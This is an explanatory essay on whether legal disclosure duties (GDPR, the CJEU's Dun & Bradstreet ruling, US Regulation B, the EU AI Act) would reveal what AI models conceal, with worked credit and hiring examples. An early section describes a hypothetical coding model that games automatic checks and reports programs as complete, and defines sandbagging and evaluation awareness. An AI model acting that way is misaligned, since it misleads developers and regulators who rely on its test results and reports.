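# Explainable AI and responsible AI as legal requirements: would disclosure rules reveal what models conceal?

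## What the law means by explanation, and what a model can conceal

Explainable AI is the branch of computer science that tries to make the outputs of artificial-intelligence (AI) systems understandable to people. Responsible AI is a looser term for the practices an organisation uses to keep such systems under control, such as risk assessment, testing, human oversight and documentation. Both were once left to researchers and company policy, but legislators have since turned parts of each into law. The European Union made a first attempt at a right to an explanation of automated decisions in its General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), and added duties in the AI Act of 2024. In the United States, California's SB 53 requires the developers of the largest models to report certain safety incidents.

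The demand for explanations grew as AI systems changed. The first commercially viable AI products, known as expert systems, applied rules that people had written down, so a person could follow their reasoning. Most systems today learn from data. A neural network turns an input into an output through layers of arithmetic, using numbers (parameters) that are set by training rather than written by a programmer. CERRE's *Effective Implementation of Requirements for High-Risk AI Systems under the AI Act* (2025), a study from a Brussels think tank, says that although billions of parameter values completely specify a large language model, a person who had them all would understand its outputs hardly any better.

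If nobody can interpret a model's inner workings, outsiders can learn about it only from its outputs, from tests, and from what its developer tells them. A disclosure duty governs what the developer tells them by legally requiring it to give specified information to a person, a customer, a regulator or the public. It is unclear whether such duties would reveal conduct that a model hides, or that its developer knows about and does not mention.

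### Transparency, interpretability and explainability

Transparency, explainability and interpretability have no agreed meanings. CERRE notes that scholars and standards bodies define them differently and sometimes use them interchangeably. The clearest official definitions come from *AI RMF 1.0*, a voluntary risk-management framework that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in 2023 and is now revising. In it, transparency concerns "what happened" in a system, explainability concerns "how" the system reached a decision, and interpretability concerns "why" it reached that decision and what the result means to the user.

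That scheme has not settled the matter, because lawyers and engineers use the words for different purposes. Gyevnar, Ferguson and Schafer (2023), in *Get Your Act Together*, compared the two vocabularies while the AI Act was still a draft. They found that engineers treat transparency as a property of an algorithm considered on its own, while lawyers treat it as a quality of the relations among a system, its users, its owners and the wider society. Lawyers value it for what it makes possible, such as working out who is to blame when a result is wrong.

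In the AI Act's preamble, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, transparency includes traceability and explainability, and also making people aware that they are communicating with an AI system. An engineer calls a decision tree transparent because anyone can read its branches. A customer-service chatbot that runs on a neural network fails that standard, but the company meets one of the Act's transparency duties if the chatbot's first message tells the customer that she is dealing with a machine.

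The gap is narrower for interpretability but still matters. Engineers tend to reserve the word "interpretable" for models simple enough to understand unaided. Gyevnar and colleagues mention a linear regression that predicts a country's population from past figures, where a reasonably skilled user can see how the data lead to the forecast. The AI Act instead requires that an organisation using a high-risk system (one in a listed sensitive field such as hiring or credit) can "interpret a system's output and use it appropriately". An organisation may be able to do this without a readable model. Nannini, in *Habemus a Right to an Explanation* (2024), cites a case study of exam-supervision software in which Panigutti and colleagues met the transparency and oversight requirements through documentation, instructions for use and organisational measures, without using any explanation technique.

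For an engineer, an output is explainable if it comes with an automatically generated account of how it was produced. Górski (2026), in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law*, gives a typical example from credit scoring, in which the applicant's age of 55 contributed 40% towards the rejection. A lawyer would still need to ask whether the bank was entitled to consider age at all. Górski draws on a philosophical distinction between the context of discovery (how someone arrived at a result) and the context of justification (the reasons that support it), and argues that consumers need the justification. A lender that explains only how it reached a decision risks what Górski calls a "regulatory fiction", which is compliance on paper without substantive effect.

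Explainability here means the degree to which someone can give the reasons for a system's output in terms the recipient can use, which is closer to the legal sense of the word. It does not require a separate explanation for each temperament and level of education. According to *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements* (Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul, 2026), a legal explanation may address a category such as the "average" patient or customer.

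An explanation can be clear and well suited to its reader but still false. Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation accurately describes what produced the output, whether or not the output was good. Sovrano and colleagues count an accurate account of a discriminatory model as faithful because it shows the discrimination. Unfaithful explanations are mainly a risk with post-hoc methods, which generate explanations after the output instead of reading them from the model's own structure. Sheh and Monteath (2018), in *Defining Explainable AI for Requirements Analysis*, point out that an infinite number of explanations fit any decision, but only one matches the process behind it. The recipient may be unable to tell whether an explanation is the true one. Sheh and Monteath would accept a plausible explanation over the true one when a service robot has merely surprised its user, but not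 for compliance or accountability. Gyevnar and colleagues consider an incorrect explanation arguably more damaging than none.

### Who owes what to whom

EU law uses "provider" for the company that builds an AI system and puts it on the market, while US state laws use "developer". The deployer is the organisation, such as a bank or an employer, that uses the system in its own work. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) sets out both roles under the AI Act, which the EU amended in 2026.

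Sovrano and colleagues find three layers of explanation duty for high-risk systems in the Act: technical documentation, instructions for the deployer, and explanations for the people a decision affects. Other laws and other parts of the Act add duties towards the public, duties to report events, and duties about process. The table sorts examples by recipient and by what the duty requires.

| Addressee | Kind of duty | Example |
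|---|---|---|
| Affected person | Explain an output, or a decision based on it | A deployer explains the part that a high-risk system played in a decision (EU AI Act) |
| Deployer | Document a system | A provider supplies instructions that cover the system's capabilities and limits (EU AI Act) |
| Regulator | Document a system | A provider draws up a technical file on design, logic and performance (EU AI Act) |
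| Regulator | Report an event | A provider of a general-purpose model with systemic risk reports serious incidents (EU AI Act) |
| Public | Document a system | A developer of generative AI discloses information about its training data (California Assembly Bill 2013) |
| None directly | Follow a process | A provider runs a risk-management system throughout the product's life (EU AI Act) |

The last row is a responsible-AI duty, which covers processes such as risk assessment, testing, human oversight and documentation rather than the explanation of an output. Outsiders learn the results only if another duty requires the provider to record or report them.

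The provider knows the most about a system, and each party further removed from it receives less information. Authorities can use the technical documentation to assess whether the system complies. The deployer gets a selection from the same material, partly, as CERRE explains, to keep the instructions concise and partly to protect trade secrets. The affected person then depends on a deployer that often did not build the system. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) notes that deployers of emotion-recognition software must inform the people exposed to it but may struggle to explain how and when such functions operate. Information about failures has to pass from deployers back to providers, because deployers are regularly the first to see them.

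One proposed remedy is to judge disclosure by its use. *Transparency as Answerability* (2026) derives what the provider must supply from the obligations a deployer already has towards the people it serves, then tests whether each party can do what its role requires. This is stricter than checking that documents exist. It also responds to a criticism, reported in *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026), that disclosure rules may be feasible and inexpensive to adopt yet give consumers no protection they can act on. Even so, a bank could have everything it needs to answer its customers and still be unaware of a model behaviour that has never come up.

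Whether a disclosure rule reveals what a model conceals depends as much on the kind of duty it imposes as on who receives the disclosure. An explanation of an output covers a single case, and a tendency that appears once in ten thousand cases may leave no trace in the others. Documentation covers what the provider has already found. An incident report comes only after something has happened and someone has noticed it. A process duty is the most likely to produce new knowledge, because it can require someone to test the model.

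### Why behaviour stays unseen

Concealed behaviour is anything a model does or tends to do that its ordinary outputs, stated reasoning or test results do not show. It can stay hidden for three reasons, which call for different remedies.

Sometimes a developer knows about a problem with its model and does not disclose it. Suppose a company tests its recruitment model, finds that it marks down people with career gaps, and publishes only an overall accuracy figure. Because the company already has this finding, a sufficiently specific rule, backed by inspections and penalties, could make it disclose the problem.

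The model may also hide the behaviour from its developer. A company might train a language model to write software and reward it whenever a program passes a set of automatic checks. The model learns to write programs that recognise the checks and return the expected answers, and its summaries describe each program as a complete solution. The developer sees high scores and reports them in good faith. More candour from the developer would not correct the report, because the developer does not know it is wrong.

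A fault may also stay hidden because nobody has tested for it. Suppose a benefits office runs a chatbot that gives sound advice in English and bad advice in Polish, and the developer has tested it only in English. An afternoon of testing in Polish would reveal the fault, but under a duty to disclose known defects, the developer can truthfully list none. Unless the law also requires testing, such a duty may even give companies a reason to avoid it, because a company that does not test has nothing to report.

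Saying that a model "hides" or "conceals" something means that what it does differs from what observers can see, and doesn't imply conscious intent. Volkswagen's diesel cars, which US regulators exposed in 2015, ran software that detected laboratory tests and cut emissions while they lasted. The intent belonged to people at the company, not to the engine controller. A trained model may conceal something without anyone having intended it, because training can reward behaviour that nobody planned.

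Two forms of the problem are sandbagging and evaluation awareness. Sandbagging is when a model deliberately underperforms on a test of its capabilities. "Deliberately" again refers to conduct, meaning that the model can do the task but does worse under test conditions. Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested, which may change how it behaves. Either can distort the test results that a developer's documentation relies on, however carefully the developer reports them.

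How well an outsider can look for such things depends on their access. Black-box access lets an examiner only submit inputs and read outputs. White-box access also lets them inspect the model's internal workings, such as its parameters and intermediate calculations. Gyevnar and colleagues, like other writers on explainable AI, use "white box" differently, to mean a model simple enough to read, such as a decision tree. An auditor can have full white-box access to a neural network and still find it very hard to understand.

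### Four questions for a disclosure duty

Whether a particular duty could bring concealed behaviour to light depends on the answers to four questions.

1. Who must tell whom what? A duty to describe a system's role in a decision does not extend to the faults that testers found in it, and a confidential report to a regulator leaves the public no wiser.

2. Does the teller have the information? A bank that buys a scoring model may know little about it beyond the instructions. The developer may not know either, because the model hides the behaviour or because nobody has looked.

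3. Could the method supply it? Behind every explanation or test result stands some technique for obtaining it, and that technique may be blind to the behaviour in question. A post-hoc explanation can be unfaithful, and a test can fail if the model recognises it.

4. Can anyone check? If no outsider can compare a company's statement with the model itself or with the records of its tests, the reader has only the company's word. Checking takes access and expertise, and usually a legal right to both the model and the records.

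## A credit refusal in Vienna: the GDPR right to an explanation

A mobile phone operator refused to enter into or extend a €10-a-month contract with a woman identified in court papers as CK. The operator relied on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria (D&B), which rated her as not creditworthy enough to pay it. Her attempts to find out why led to *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), in which the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) set out what an explanation of an automated decision must contain.

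She relied on two provisions of the GDPR. Article 22 restricts fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly serious effects on a person. If the GDPR allows such a decision because a contract requires it or she has consented, she can still demand human intervention, give her point of view and contest the result. Article 15(1)(h) entitles her to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

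The operator made the decision, but D&B had the scoring method. The Court had addressed this situation in its 2023 SCHUFA judgment. Richard de la Tour (2024) recalled in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* that, under that judgment, producing a score already counts as an automated decision if the company that receives it draws strongly on it. He wrote as Advocate General, an adviser whose opinions do not bind the Court. On this reading, CK could ask D&B how the score worked.

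The Austrian data protection authority ordered D&B to explain. D&B went to the Federal Administrative Court and argued that trade secrecy protected everything beyond what it had already told CK. In 2019 the court ruled against D&B. The company had sent CK a score and a statement that it had given certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting", and the court held that she could not understand from this how it had reached the score. The decision became final, but D&B supplied nothing more. The City of Vienna, responsible for enforcement, declined to act because it thought D&B had already done enough. CK then took the city to Vienna's Administrative Court, which had to decide exactly what D&B was required to tell her.

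The Vienna court saw clear signs that the information D&B had given CK was false, a more serious problem than missing detail. The score D&B had sent her showed very good credit standing, while the profile behind the refusal showed that she could not afford €10 a month. The court reasoned that the right of access would be useless if she could not check what D&B told her, because any company could send incorrect information.

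A court-appointed expert listed what CK should receive: the personal data that went into the score, the mathematical formula, the value D&B had assigned to her on each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. To let her check this information, D&B would also have to disclose scores it had calculated for other people under the same rule. According to Richard de la Tour's account of the expert's report, this meant at least 25 comparable cases, with names included. In February 2022 the Vienna court asked the CJEU how much of this the GDPR requires.

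### What the Court requires

The CJEU held that CK was entitled to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her personal data to obtain the result. The word "actually" means that the explanation must be faithful, so a plausible account of some other procedure would not be enough. The Court reasoned that the right exists to let people contest decisions, which they cannot do effectively without understanding the reasons. CK must be able to understand which of her data the company used, and the company must explain the calculation even if it is complex.

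The Court considered that sending CK a complex formula or a detailed description of every step would not be enough, because neither is concise and intelligible, as the GDPR requires. For profiling like hers, it suggested that the Vienna court could find it sufficient to tell her how far a change in her data would have led to a different result. Computer scientists call this a counterfactual explanation. The Court did not say that a counterfactual will always be enough.

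It also dealt with the apparent mismatch between the two results. If D&B had not given CK the profile it made for the phone operator, she could obtain that profile under her right of access to her own data. D&B would also have to explain why the results differed and how it produced the one that counted against her. A company cannot meet this duty by explaining a score that was not used in the decision.

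Richard de la Tour had proposed a stricter test, under which the information should let the person check that there is an "objectively verifiable consistency and causal link" between the method and the result. The Court followed his opinion on several points but did not repeat this test. It discussed whether CK could verify the accuracy of her personal data, and referred her to a different part of Article 15 for that. The explanation therefore has to be true, but the Court did not say that the recipient must be able to verify it.

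### A scorecard with three inputs

A hypothetical scorecard shows how much the form of an explanation matters. A phone company adds up points for an applicant's age, time at the current address and neighbourhood index. The index runs from 0 to 100 and reflects how reliably people in the area pay their bills. The company accepts anyone with a total of 100 or more.

| Input | Points | Applicant's value | Applicant's points |
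|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 1 per year | 30 | 30 |
| Time at current address | 4 per year | 2 years | 8 |
| Neighbourhood index | 1 per index point | 50 | 50 |
| Total | | | 88 |

The applicant falls 12 points short, and the company refuses her.

Suppose the company sends her the formula, *score = age + 4 × years at address + neighbourhood index*, along with her three values. She can recalculate the 88 points and see that a year at her address counts for as much as four years of age. She does not know how close she came to approval unless the company adds the cut-off. She also does not learn how it compiles the index, or why her neighbours' unpaid bills should affect her. Most people could follow this short formula, but the Court was concerned with complex ones. Even so, of the three disclosures here, only a formula with its values would let an expert recompute the score and catch a false account.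 The Court's insistence on intelligibility pushes companies towards explanations that are easier to read but harder to check.

Now suppose the company tells her only that it used her age, address history and postcode. She can object to a category or correct an error, such as a wrong date of birth, but she cannot tell which item mattered most, whether it counted for or against her, or that "postcode" stands for an index of other people's payment habits. D&B gave CK information of this kind and added a remark about equal weighting, but the remark did not help her understand her score.

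Finally, the company could write that it would have accepted her if she had lived at her address for five years. This is true, because 30 + 20 + 50 makes 100, and it is the most useful of the three disclosures to her. But the company chooses which change to mention, and it could also truthfully say that she would have passed at 42 or with a neighbourhood index of 62. By mentioning only her time at the address, it keeps age and neighbourhood out of the discussion without saying anything false.

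A fuller version would give the change needed in each input while the others stayed the same: three more years at the address, 12 more years of age, or 12 more index points. She could work out the relative weights from these figures, because each is the 12-point shortfall divided by the input's points per unit. The Court referred to variation in "the personal data taken into account", which gives an applicant some basis for asking for the full set of changes. The calculation works because the scorecard adds up the points from each input. In a neural network, the effect of one input can depend on all the others, so lenders use post-hoc methods such as SHAP, which divides an output among the inputs.

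### Who examines a trade secret

Austrian law generally excluded access where it would compromise a business or trade secret. The CJEU held that the GDPR does not allow such a rule, because the competing interests must be weighed case by case and a member state cannot fix the result in advance. A company that believes an explanation would expose a trade secret or other people's personal data must give the protected information to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the interests and decides how much the applicant may see.

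This procedure lets someone outside the company see the real scoring method. The Vienna court had hoped to use it to decide whether the material was a trade secret and to verify that D&B's explanation was accurate. The CJEU's answer covers the balancing of interests and does not expressly require the authority to compare the explanation with the method. Nothing in the judgment prevents such a comparison, and an authority with both documents would be well placed to make it, although it might need an expert, as the Vienna court did. The applicant would still have to trust the result because, as the Vienna court acknowledged, the person concerned may be unable to check details that only the authority sees.

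The procedure may also be rarely used. Richard de la Tour expected few conflicts with trade secrecy because, in his view, companies do not have to disclose their algorithms to applicants. A company that sends a short, incomplete explanation and claims no secret has no reason to submit anything for review. The applicant would have to complain, and she would need some grounds to suspect that the explanation was incomplete.

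### Reasons for refusal in the United States

American lenders have a narrower duty with more detailed rules. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids discrimination in lending, and Regulation B, which implements it, requires a lender to notify an applicant of its decision within 30 days of receiving a complete application. A lender that refuses credit must give specific reasons or tell the applicant of the right to receive them. America's Credit Unions' *Adverse Action... What's the Reason?*, guidance from a trade association, quotes the rule that failure to reach a qualifying score is not a sufficient reason.

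The official commentary on the rule, CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, comes from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal agency for consumer lending. It requires reasons that accurately describe the factors "actually considered or scored", which is close to the wording of the EU judgment. A lender must disclose every factor that was a principal reason for the refusal, even one whose connection with creditworthiness is unclear to the applicant, such as the age of a car. But the lender need not say how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so "length of residence" is enough. The commentary also says that giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help.

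The CFPB also describes acceptable ways of choosing the reasons, such as comparing the applicant's points on each factor with the average among people who only just passed. Suppose that in the invented scorecard those averages are 38 points for age, 20 for time at the address and 42 for neighbourhood. The applicant is 12 points below average on time at the address and 8 below on age, so the notice would list those two factors (the Act permits some scoring systems to consider age). It would omit the neighbourhood index, which supplied more than half her points, because she scored above average on it. She would learn what counted against her but not that five years at her address would have been enough to pass.

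The American rules also put the duty to explain on the lender, whereas in CK's case the scoring company owed the explanation. The lender must give the reasons for its own decision, and it cannot meet that duty by passing on the key factors behind a credit score it bought. A lender that relies on someone else's model must therefore find out enough about it to say why it refused the applicant.

The CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) covered refusal notices for credit decisions based on complex algorithms, and Circular 2023-03 covered the proper use of the agency's sample forms. The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* records that the agency withdrew both on 12 May 2025, and there is no sign that it has reissued either. They were among 67 documents withdrawn in one notice. According to the National Consumer Law Center's *Federal Agency Interpretation*, the notice cited a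 policy against issuing guidance and did not dispute the documents' content. The regulation and its commentary remain in force, and the commentary contains no exception for models that are too complex to explain.

A change to the discrimination rules may matter more for hidden factors. Until July 2026, Regulation B recognised an "effects test", under which a neutral-looking lending policy could be unlawful because it disproportionately harmed a protected group. The CFPB has removed that test. National Law Review's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* explains that neutral criteria now count as discrimination only if they are proxies that someone designed or applied to intentionally favour or disadvantage a group. Mondaq's *CFPB Significantly Revises Equal Credit Opportunity Act Rule, Regulation B* concludes that creditors no longer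 need to guard against unintentional discrimination that arises as their credit models change.

A lender that does not know that its model uses rental history as a stand-in for race therefore has one less legal reason to find out, but some pressure remains. The CFPB's July 2026 examination procedures still include a module on model risks, according to National Law Review's *CFPB Updates ECOA Baseline Review Procedures*. In November 2026, PYMNTS's *Fed's AI Warning Puts Banks' Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* reported a Federal Reserve warning that rent and employment records can act as proxies for unfair lending.

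### Justification instead of technical explanation

Some lawyers think both systems ask for the wrong thing. Górski, whose distinction between discovering a result and justifying it came up earlier, argued in August 2026 that a refused borrower needs an argument she can answer. He compares the lender to a judge, who must give reasons based on facts and law but need not describe the firing of her neurons or how her mind wandered during the hearing. If she relies on an expert witness, she cannot simply report that an expert has decided the case. Likewise, a bank that buys a credit score should do more than report it. It should set out the facts, the legal and contractual provisions that apply, and the reasoning that leads from them to the refusal.

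He finds support in the EU's Consumer Credit Directive, which entitles borrowers to a clear explanation of a creditworthiness assessment that involves automated processing, including its logic, its risks and its effects on the decision. He reads this right as displacing the similar one in Article 86 of the AI Act for credit scoring. The directive also limits lenders to relevant and accurate information about income, expenses and other financial and economic circumstances. The company with the invented scorecard would have difficulty fitting a neighbourhood index into that description. Requiring the company to defend each factor could expose a bad one, whereas a technically accurate explanation would only list it.

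But justification is a poor way to find factors that a company has not disclosed. A judge's written reasons may differ from what actually persuaded her, and Górski accepts this as normal. A bank could refuse someone because of her neighbourhood and then justify the refusal with a legally sound argument about her low income that had nothing to do with the model. Górski suggests that large language models might one day draft such justifications, but warns that they can present false information as fact. He does not discuss the D&B judgment, which supplies the safeguard his proposal needs by requiring the reasons to describe the procedure the company actually applied. A borrower could reasonably ask for both an accurate account of what the model did and a defence of it.

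### When the explanation leaves out a factor

Suppose the phone company also deducts 15 points from anyone who applies from a prepaid phone, and does not mention it. The deduction is part of the procedure "actually applied", and the company used data about the applicant's prepaid phone. An explanation covering only the three published inputs would therefore breach Article 15(1)(h) as the CJEU interprets it. The company has the missing information and could easily supply it.

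Whether anyone notices the deduction depends on the applicant's other points. A man of 40 with four years at his address and an index of 48 has 104 points on the published inputs, but the deduction lowers his score to 89. His explanation implies acceptance but his letter refuses him, which is the kind of contradiction that gave CK her case. The woman with 88 points drops to 73, and her explanation agrees with the result. If she stays at the same address for three more years, the longer residence and her age will bring her to 103 published points, but the company will refuse her again, and only then will she have a reason to complain. After a complaint, the data protection authority can demand all the information it needs under the GDPR, including the full scoring rules.

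The company might reply that it left out the deduction to keep the explanation concise. That argument should fail for a factor that changed the result, but the judgment sets no threshold for how much influence a factor must have before the company has to mention it. The American rule is more definite, because a lender may not omit any principal reason.

The ruling is harder to apply when a company does not know how its model uses the data. A company can normally list the data it feeds into a model, but it may not know how the model combines them. A trained model might treat a certain mix of postcode, phone type and time of application as a sign of recent immigration and lower those applicants' scores, although nobody at the company intended this or has noticed it. The company must explain what it applied even if it did not know about it, and complexity is no excuse, so an explanation that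 omits the pattern arguably falls short. The company could answer that it had correctly listed every input. The Court was considering a score for which an expert expected to find a formula and a table of values, and it did not decide whether a pattern that nobody has identified is a "principle" the company applied.

The Court's suggestion about changed data helps somewhat, because a company can rerun its model with altered inputs without understanding how it works. If changing the phone type turns a refusal into an acceptance, the phone type matters, whatever the company believed. But someone must think of trying that change, and one applicant's result reveals little about a pattern across thousands. The Vienna expert's list of comparable cases would have revealed more. A few dozen profiles might be enough to expose a flat 15-point deduction, since applicants with the same published points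 would have different scores. A subtler pattern would take far more profiles. The CJEU did not require D&B to give CK such a list, but an authority or court can examine other people's profiles in confidence when it decides what she may see.

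## An applicant rejected by a high-risk system under the EU AI Act

CK had to complain to an authority and go to court before anyone outside D&B examined how it had scored her. The EU AI Act puts duties on companies earlier, before a high-risk system goes on sale.

In an invented case, Elena applies to a supermarket chain in March 2028 for a job as a warehouse planner. The chain receives 240 CVs, ranks them with software from a specialist company, and has a recruiter read the top 30. Elena ranks 171st and gets a standard rejection. The software lowers the rank of anyone with a distance-learning degree, a pattern it learned from years of hiring decisions by managers who preferred universities they knew. Neither the software company (the provider) nor the chain (the deployer) knows this.

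Annex III of the Act lists software that filters job applications or evaluates candidates as high-risk. The Act exempts some tools that only do preparatory work for a human decision, and the provider might claim that exemption because a recruiter makes the final choice. The European Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026 would make that claim difficult. Mondaq's *EU AI Act* says that under the draft, human involvement does not remove high-risk status. Recruitment tools can count as high-risk if they materially influence the decision, according to Angene (2026), in *EU Commission publishes draft guidelines on high-risk AI*. The law firm Cuatrecasas adds that a system that profiles people can never use the exemption, and ranking candidates by their CVs very likely counts as profiling.

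### When the rules apply

The high-risk rules were due to start on 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The rules will now apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already need safety approval, such as medical devices.

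Elena applied after the first date, but it also matters when the software was first sold. If the provider lawfully sold even one copy before 2 December 2027, it can keep selling the same model without meeting the new requirements until it significantly changes the design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case, but a supermarket's software has no such deadline. Providers therefore have a reason to launch early and then leave the design alone. This example assumes that the supermarket's software launched in January 2028.

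The starting date of Elena's right to an explanation under Article 86 is less certain. Austria's social affairs ministry (Sozialministerium) gave it as 2 August 2026 in its *Enlightenment 4.0 Consumer manual* (2025), and the Omnibus did not postpone that article. But the right covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that classify them do not apply until December 2027, so it seems unsettled whether anyone can use the right before then.

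### The technical file and the logs

Article 11 requires the provider to draw up technical documentation that demonstrates compliance and lets authorities assess it. The minimum contents, listed in Annex IV, include the system's general logic, its main design choices, what it optimises for, where its training data came from and how the provider tested the system, with signed test reports and measures of "potentially discriminatory impacts". The European Union now lets small and medium-sized companies, and some larger ones, supply these elements on a simplified form.

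Suppose the provider compared rankings for men and women and for different age groups, and found only small differences. The file contains an accurate account of these results but nothing about distance learning. Article 10 requires providers to examine their data for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination, but it doesn't list which traits to check. A distance-learning degree is not a protected characteristic, but it could be a proxy for one, for instance if disabled people are more likely to study from home.

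To find that out, the provider would need to know which applicants are disabled. The Act lets it use such sensitive data to detect bias, under strict safeguards, if no other data would work. The Omnibus gave deployers a similar permission, so the supermarket may test for a link with disability, but this provision "does not create any obligation" to look for bias.

No outsider has to read the file before the software goes on sale. Hummel, Stenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Bidirectional Relationship Between XAI and Regulation*, describe two ways to certify a high-risk system: the provider assesses it, or an accredited outside organisation does. The Act prescribes self-assessment for hiring software. The provider then keeps the file for ten years in case an authority asks for it.

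Article 12 requires the system to allow the "automatic recording of events" throughout its lifetime, so that people can trace risks and monitor its operation. It does not specify what a CV-ranking system must record about each candidate. A log entry might show only that version 2.1 ranked Elena 171st on 3 March, without the reason. If the log also keeps the scores and a link to each CV, an investigator could later compare candidates. The provider and the chain must keep the logs under their control for at least six months, unless other law requires something different, so Elena's may have been deleted if she waits until November to complain.

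### What the employer and its recruiter receive

The supermarket chain gets instructions for use, but not the technical file. Under the amended text on the European Commission's *Article 13* page, the instructions must include the system's purpose, its tested accuracy and any "known or foreseeable" circumstance that may put fundamental rights at risk. They must also cover its performance for particular groups "when appropriate", and its ability to supply information relevant to explaining an output "where applicable".

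The provider does not know about the distance-learning penalty, so whether it should have warned the chain depends on what was foreseeable. An authority could argue that anyone who trains a system on old hiring decisions should expect it to reproduce the managers' preferences. The provider could reply that it expected the system to reproduce some preferences but could not have foreseen this one. A warning that "the system may reflect past hiring patterns" might satisfy both the authority and the provider, but it would give the recruiter almost no information.

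On the recruiter's side, Article 14 requires a design that lets the people overseeing the system understand its capacities and limits, stay aware of the tendency to trust it too much, and "disregard, override or reverse" its output. Hummel and colleagues note that the employer must assign this oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

The recruiter can therefore move Elena to the top of the list, but she has never opened Elena's CV. If she also read ten CVs at random from the 210 below her cut-off, she would have about a one-in-twenty chance of reaching Elena's. If she did reach it, she might think 171st was too low for a good candidate, but she could not tell from one odd ranking that the degree was the cause or that others were affected too.

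### A purpose without a method

Article 13 requires the provider to make the system's output interpretable to the deployer but lets the provider choose how. The software company could show the recruiter a chart of the factors that raised or lowered each candidate's rank, use a simpler model that a trained person can read, or supply a written guide to what the ranks mean and when to distrust them. Any of these approaches could plausibly comply, depending on the system and who uses it.

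Article 13 also contains no measure of faithfulness. Its closest requirement is that the instructions be "concise, complete, correct and clear". A false description of how the system works would fail that test, but it is much less clear that the test applies to an explanation the software generates for each CV. Suppose the chart attributes Elena's rank to limited experience when her degree was the real cause. The recruiter would find the chart easy to interpret but would be wrong about the reason for Elena's rank. The Act's accuracy requirements concern how well the system performs its task, which a provider can measure without checking the chart.

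Hummel and colleagues, whose team included lawyers and software engineers, examined the problem using a real system that predicts how long patients will stay in intensive care. Coordinators use the predictions when deciding who can move to another ward. The team observes that the Act imposes obligations "without concrete technical requirements" and contains little about end users, here the clinicians. It concludes that explanation methods can help with transparency and oversight but cannot secure compliance alone. Designers therefore need to work out who needs to understand what before choosing a method. In Elena's case, the Act gives duties to the software company and the supermarket, but a recruiter with 240 CVs on her screen has to make sense of the ranking.

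Leaving the explanation method open makes sense because a technique that suits a credit score may be useless for a language model that reads CVs, and a statute that named one would soon be out of date. The Act relies on technical standards for the detail, and a provider that follows the official ones is presumed to comply. The European Commission's *General FAQ* lists logging, transparency, human oversight and accuracy among the subjects on which the Commission has requested standards. A test of whether explanations are faithful would fit most naturally under transparency or oversight.

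Those standards are late. In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC, the European bodies that write them, adopted emergency measures to have the main ones available by the last quarter of 2026 (CEN and CENELEC, 2025). The measures included a small group to finish six badly delayed drafts. The logging standard, CEN and CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), was still a draft out for comment in May 2026. In June, Smith (2026) noted in *Two standards, one architecture* that neither this draft nor its international counterpart was final. Andres Ojaver, a data-privacy consultant, said in October that the Commission was still issuing guidelines and member states were still setting up their supervisory authorities (Report, *Mandatory requirements for high-risk AI systems in EU postponed*, 2026).

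### What Elena can demand

The text on the European Commission's *Article 86* page gives Elena her own right to obtain from the supermarket "clear and meaningful explanations of the role of the AI system" in the procedure and of "the main elements of the decision taken". The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects on her that she considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. She does not have to prove discrimination first. The supermarket must also tell her that it uses a high-risk system in decisions about applicants, so she should know to ask for an explanation.

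The chain might reply that its software compared Elena's qualifications and experience with the job description and ranked her 171st of 240, and that a recruiter considered the first 30. This reply is true and describes the system's role and arguably the main elements of the decision, but Elena cannot tell from it that her degree counted against her. The European consumer organisation BEUC would probably call it inadequate. BEUC argues in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that what people learn under Article 86 must enable them to challenge the decision effectively, though the article itself does not say so.

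The right has three exceptions. It does not cover critical infrastructure, EU or national law can restrict it, and it applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right. Because of the last exception, AlgoSoc expects Article 86 to have a limited effect alongside the GDPR.

Elena could rely on the GDPR or Article 86 of the AI Act, depending on how the recruiter used the ranking. The recruiter never saw her CV, so the ranking effectively decided the outcome, and she could argue that this was an automated decision under the GDPR. If she succeeded, she would be entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied", which is a stronger claim than Article 86 would give her. Had the recruiter read her CV carefully and rejected her with the ranking in mind, the GDPR argument would be weaker and she would need Article 86.

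South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, also treats hiring as a sensitive, or "high-impact", use. Its Article 34 requires companies to prepare and carry out a plan for explaining the AI's final result, the main criteria behind it and an overview of the training data. The list is more specific than Article 86, and "main criteria" comes closer to what Elena needs. But unlike Article 86, the Korean duty extends only as far as is technically feasible. A company with an opaque model could therefore argue, with some legal support, that it has no reliable way to identify the criteria.

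### Trade secrets and the authorities

In *Secrecy Without Oversight*, Gauci, a practising lawyer in Malta, argues that confidentiality claims under Article 78, which protects trade secrets, could make these duties ineffective. In his account, a company can claim secrecy with little evidence, hand over redacted documents and leave the authority to pursue the rest. He wants companies to justify each claim within 30 days or give the authority access in a secure environment.

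Article 78 gives companies less protection than Gauci suggests. It requires authorities to protect the confidential information they obtain, but does not give providers a general right to withhold it. Gauci treats "strictly necessary" as a high threshold for disclosure, but in the passage he later quotes, the phrase limits which data an authority may request. Article 74 gives authorities full access to providers' documentation and their training and testing datasets. Authorities can also obtain source code if they need it to assess compliance and other checks have proved insufficient.

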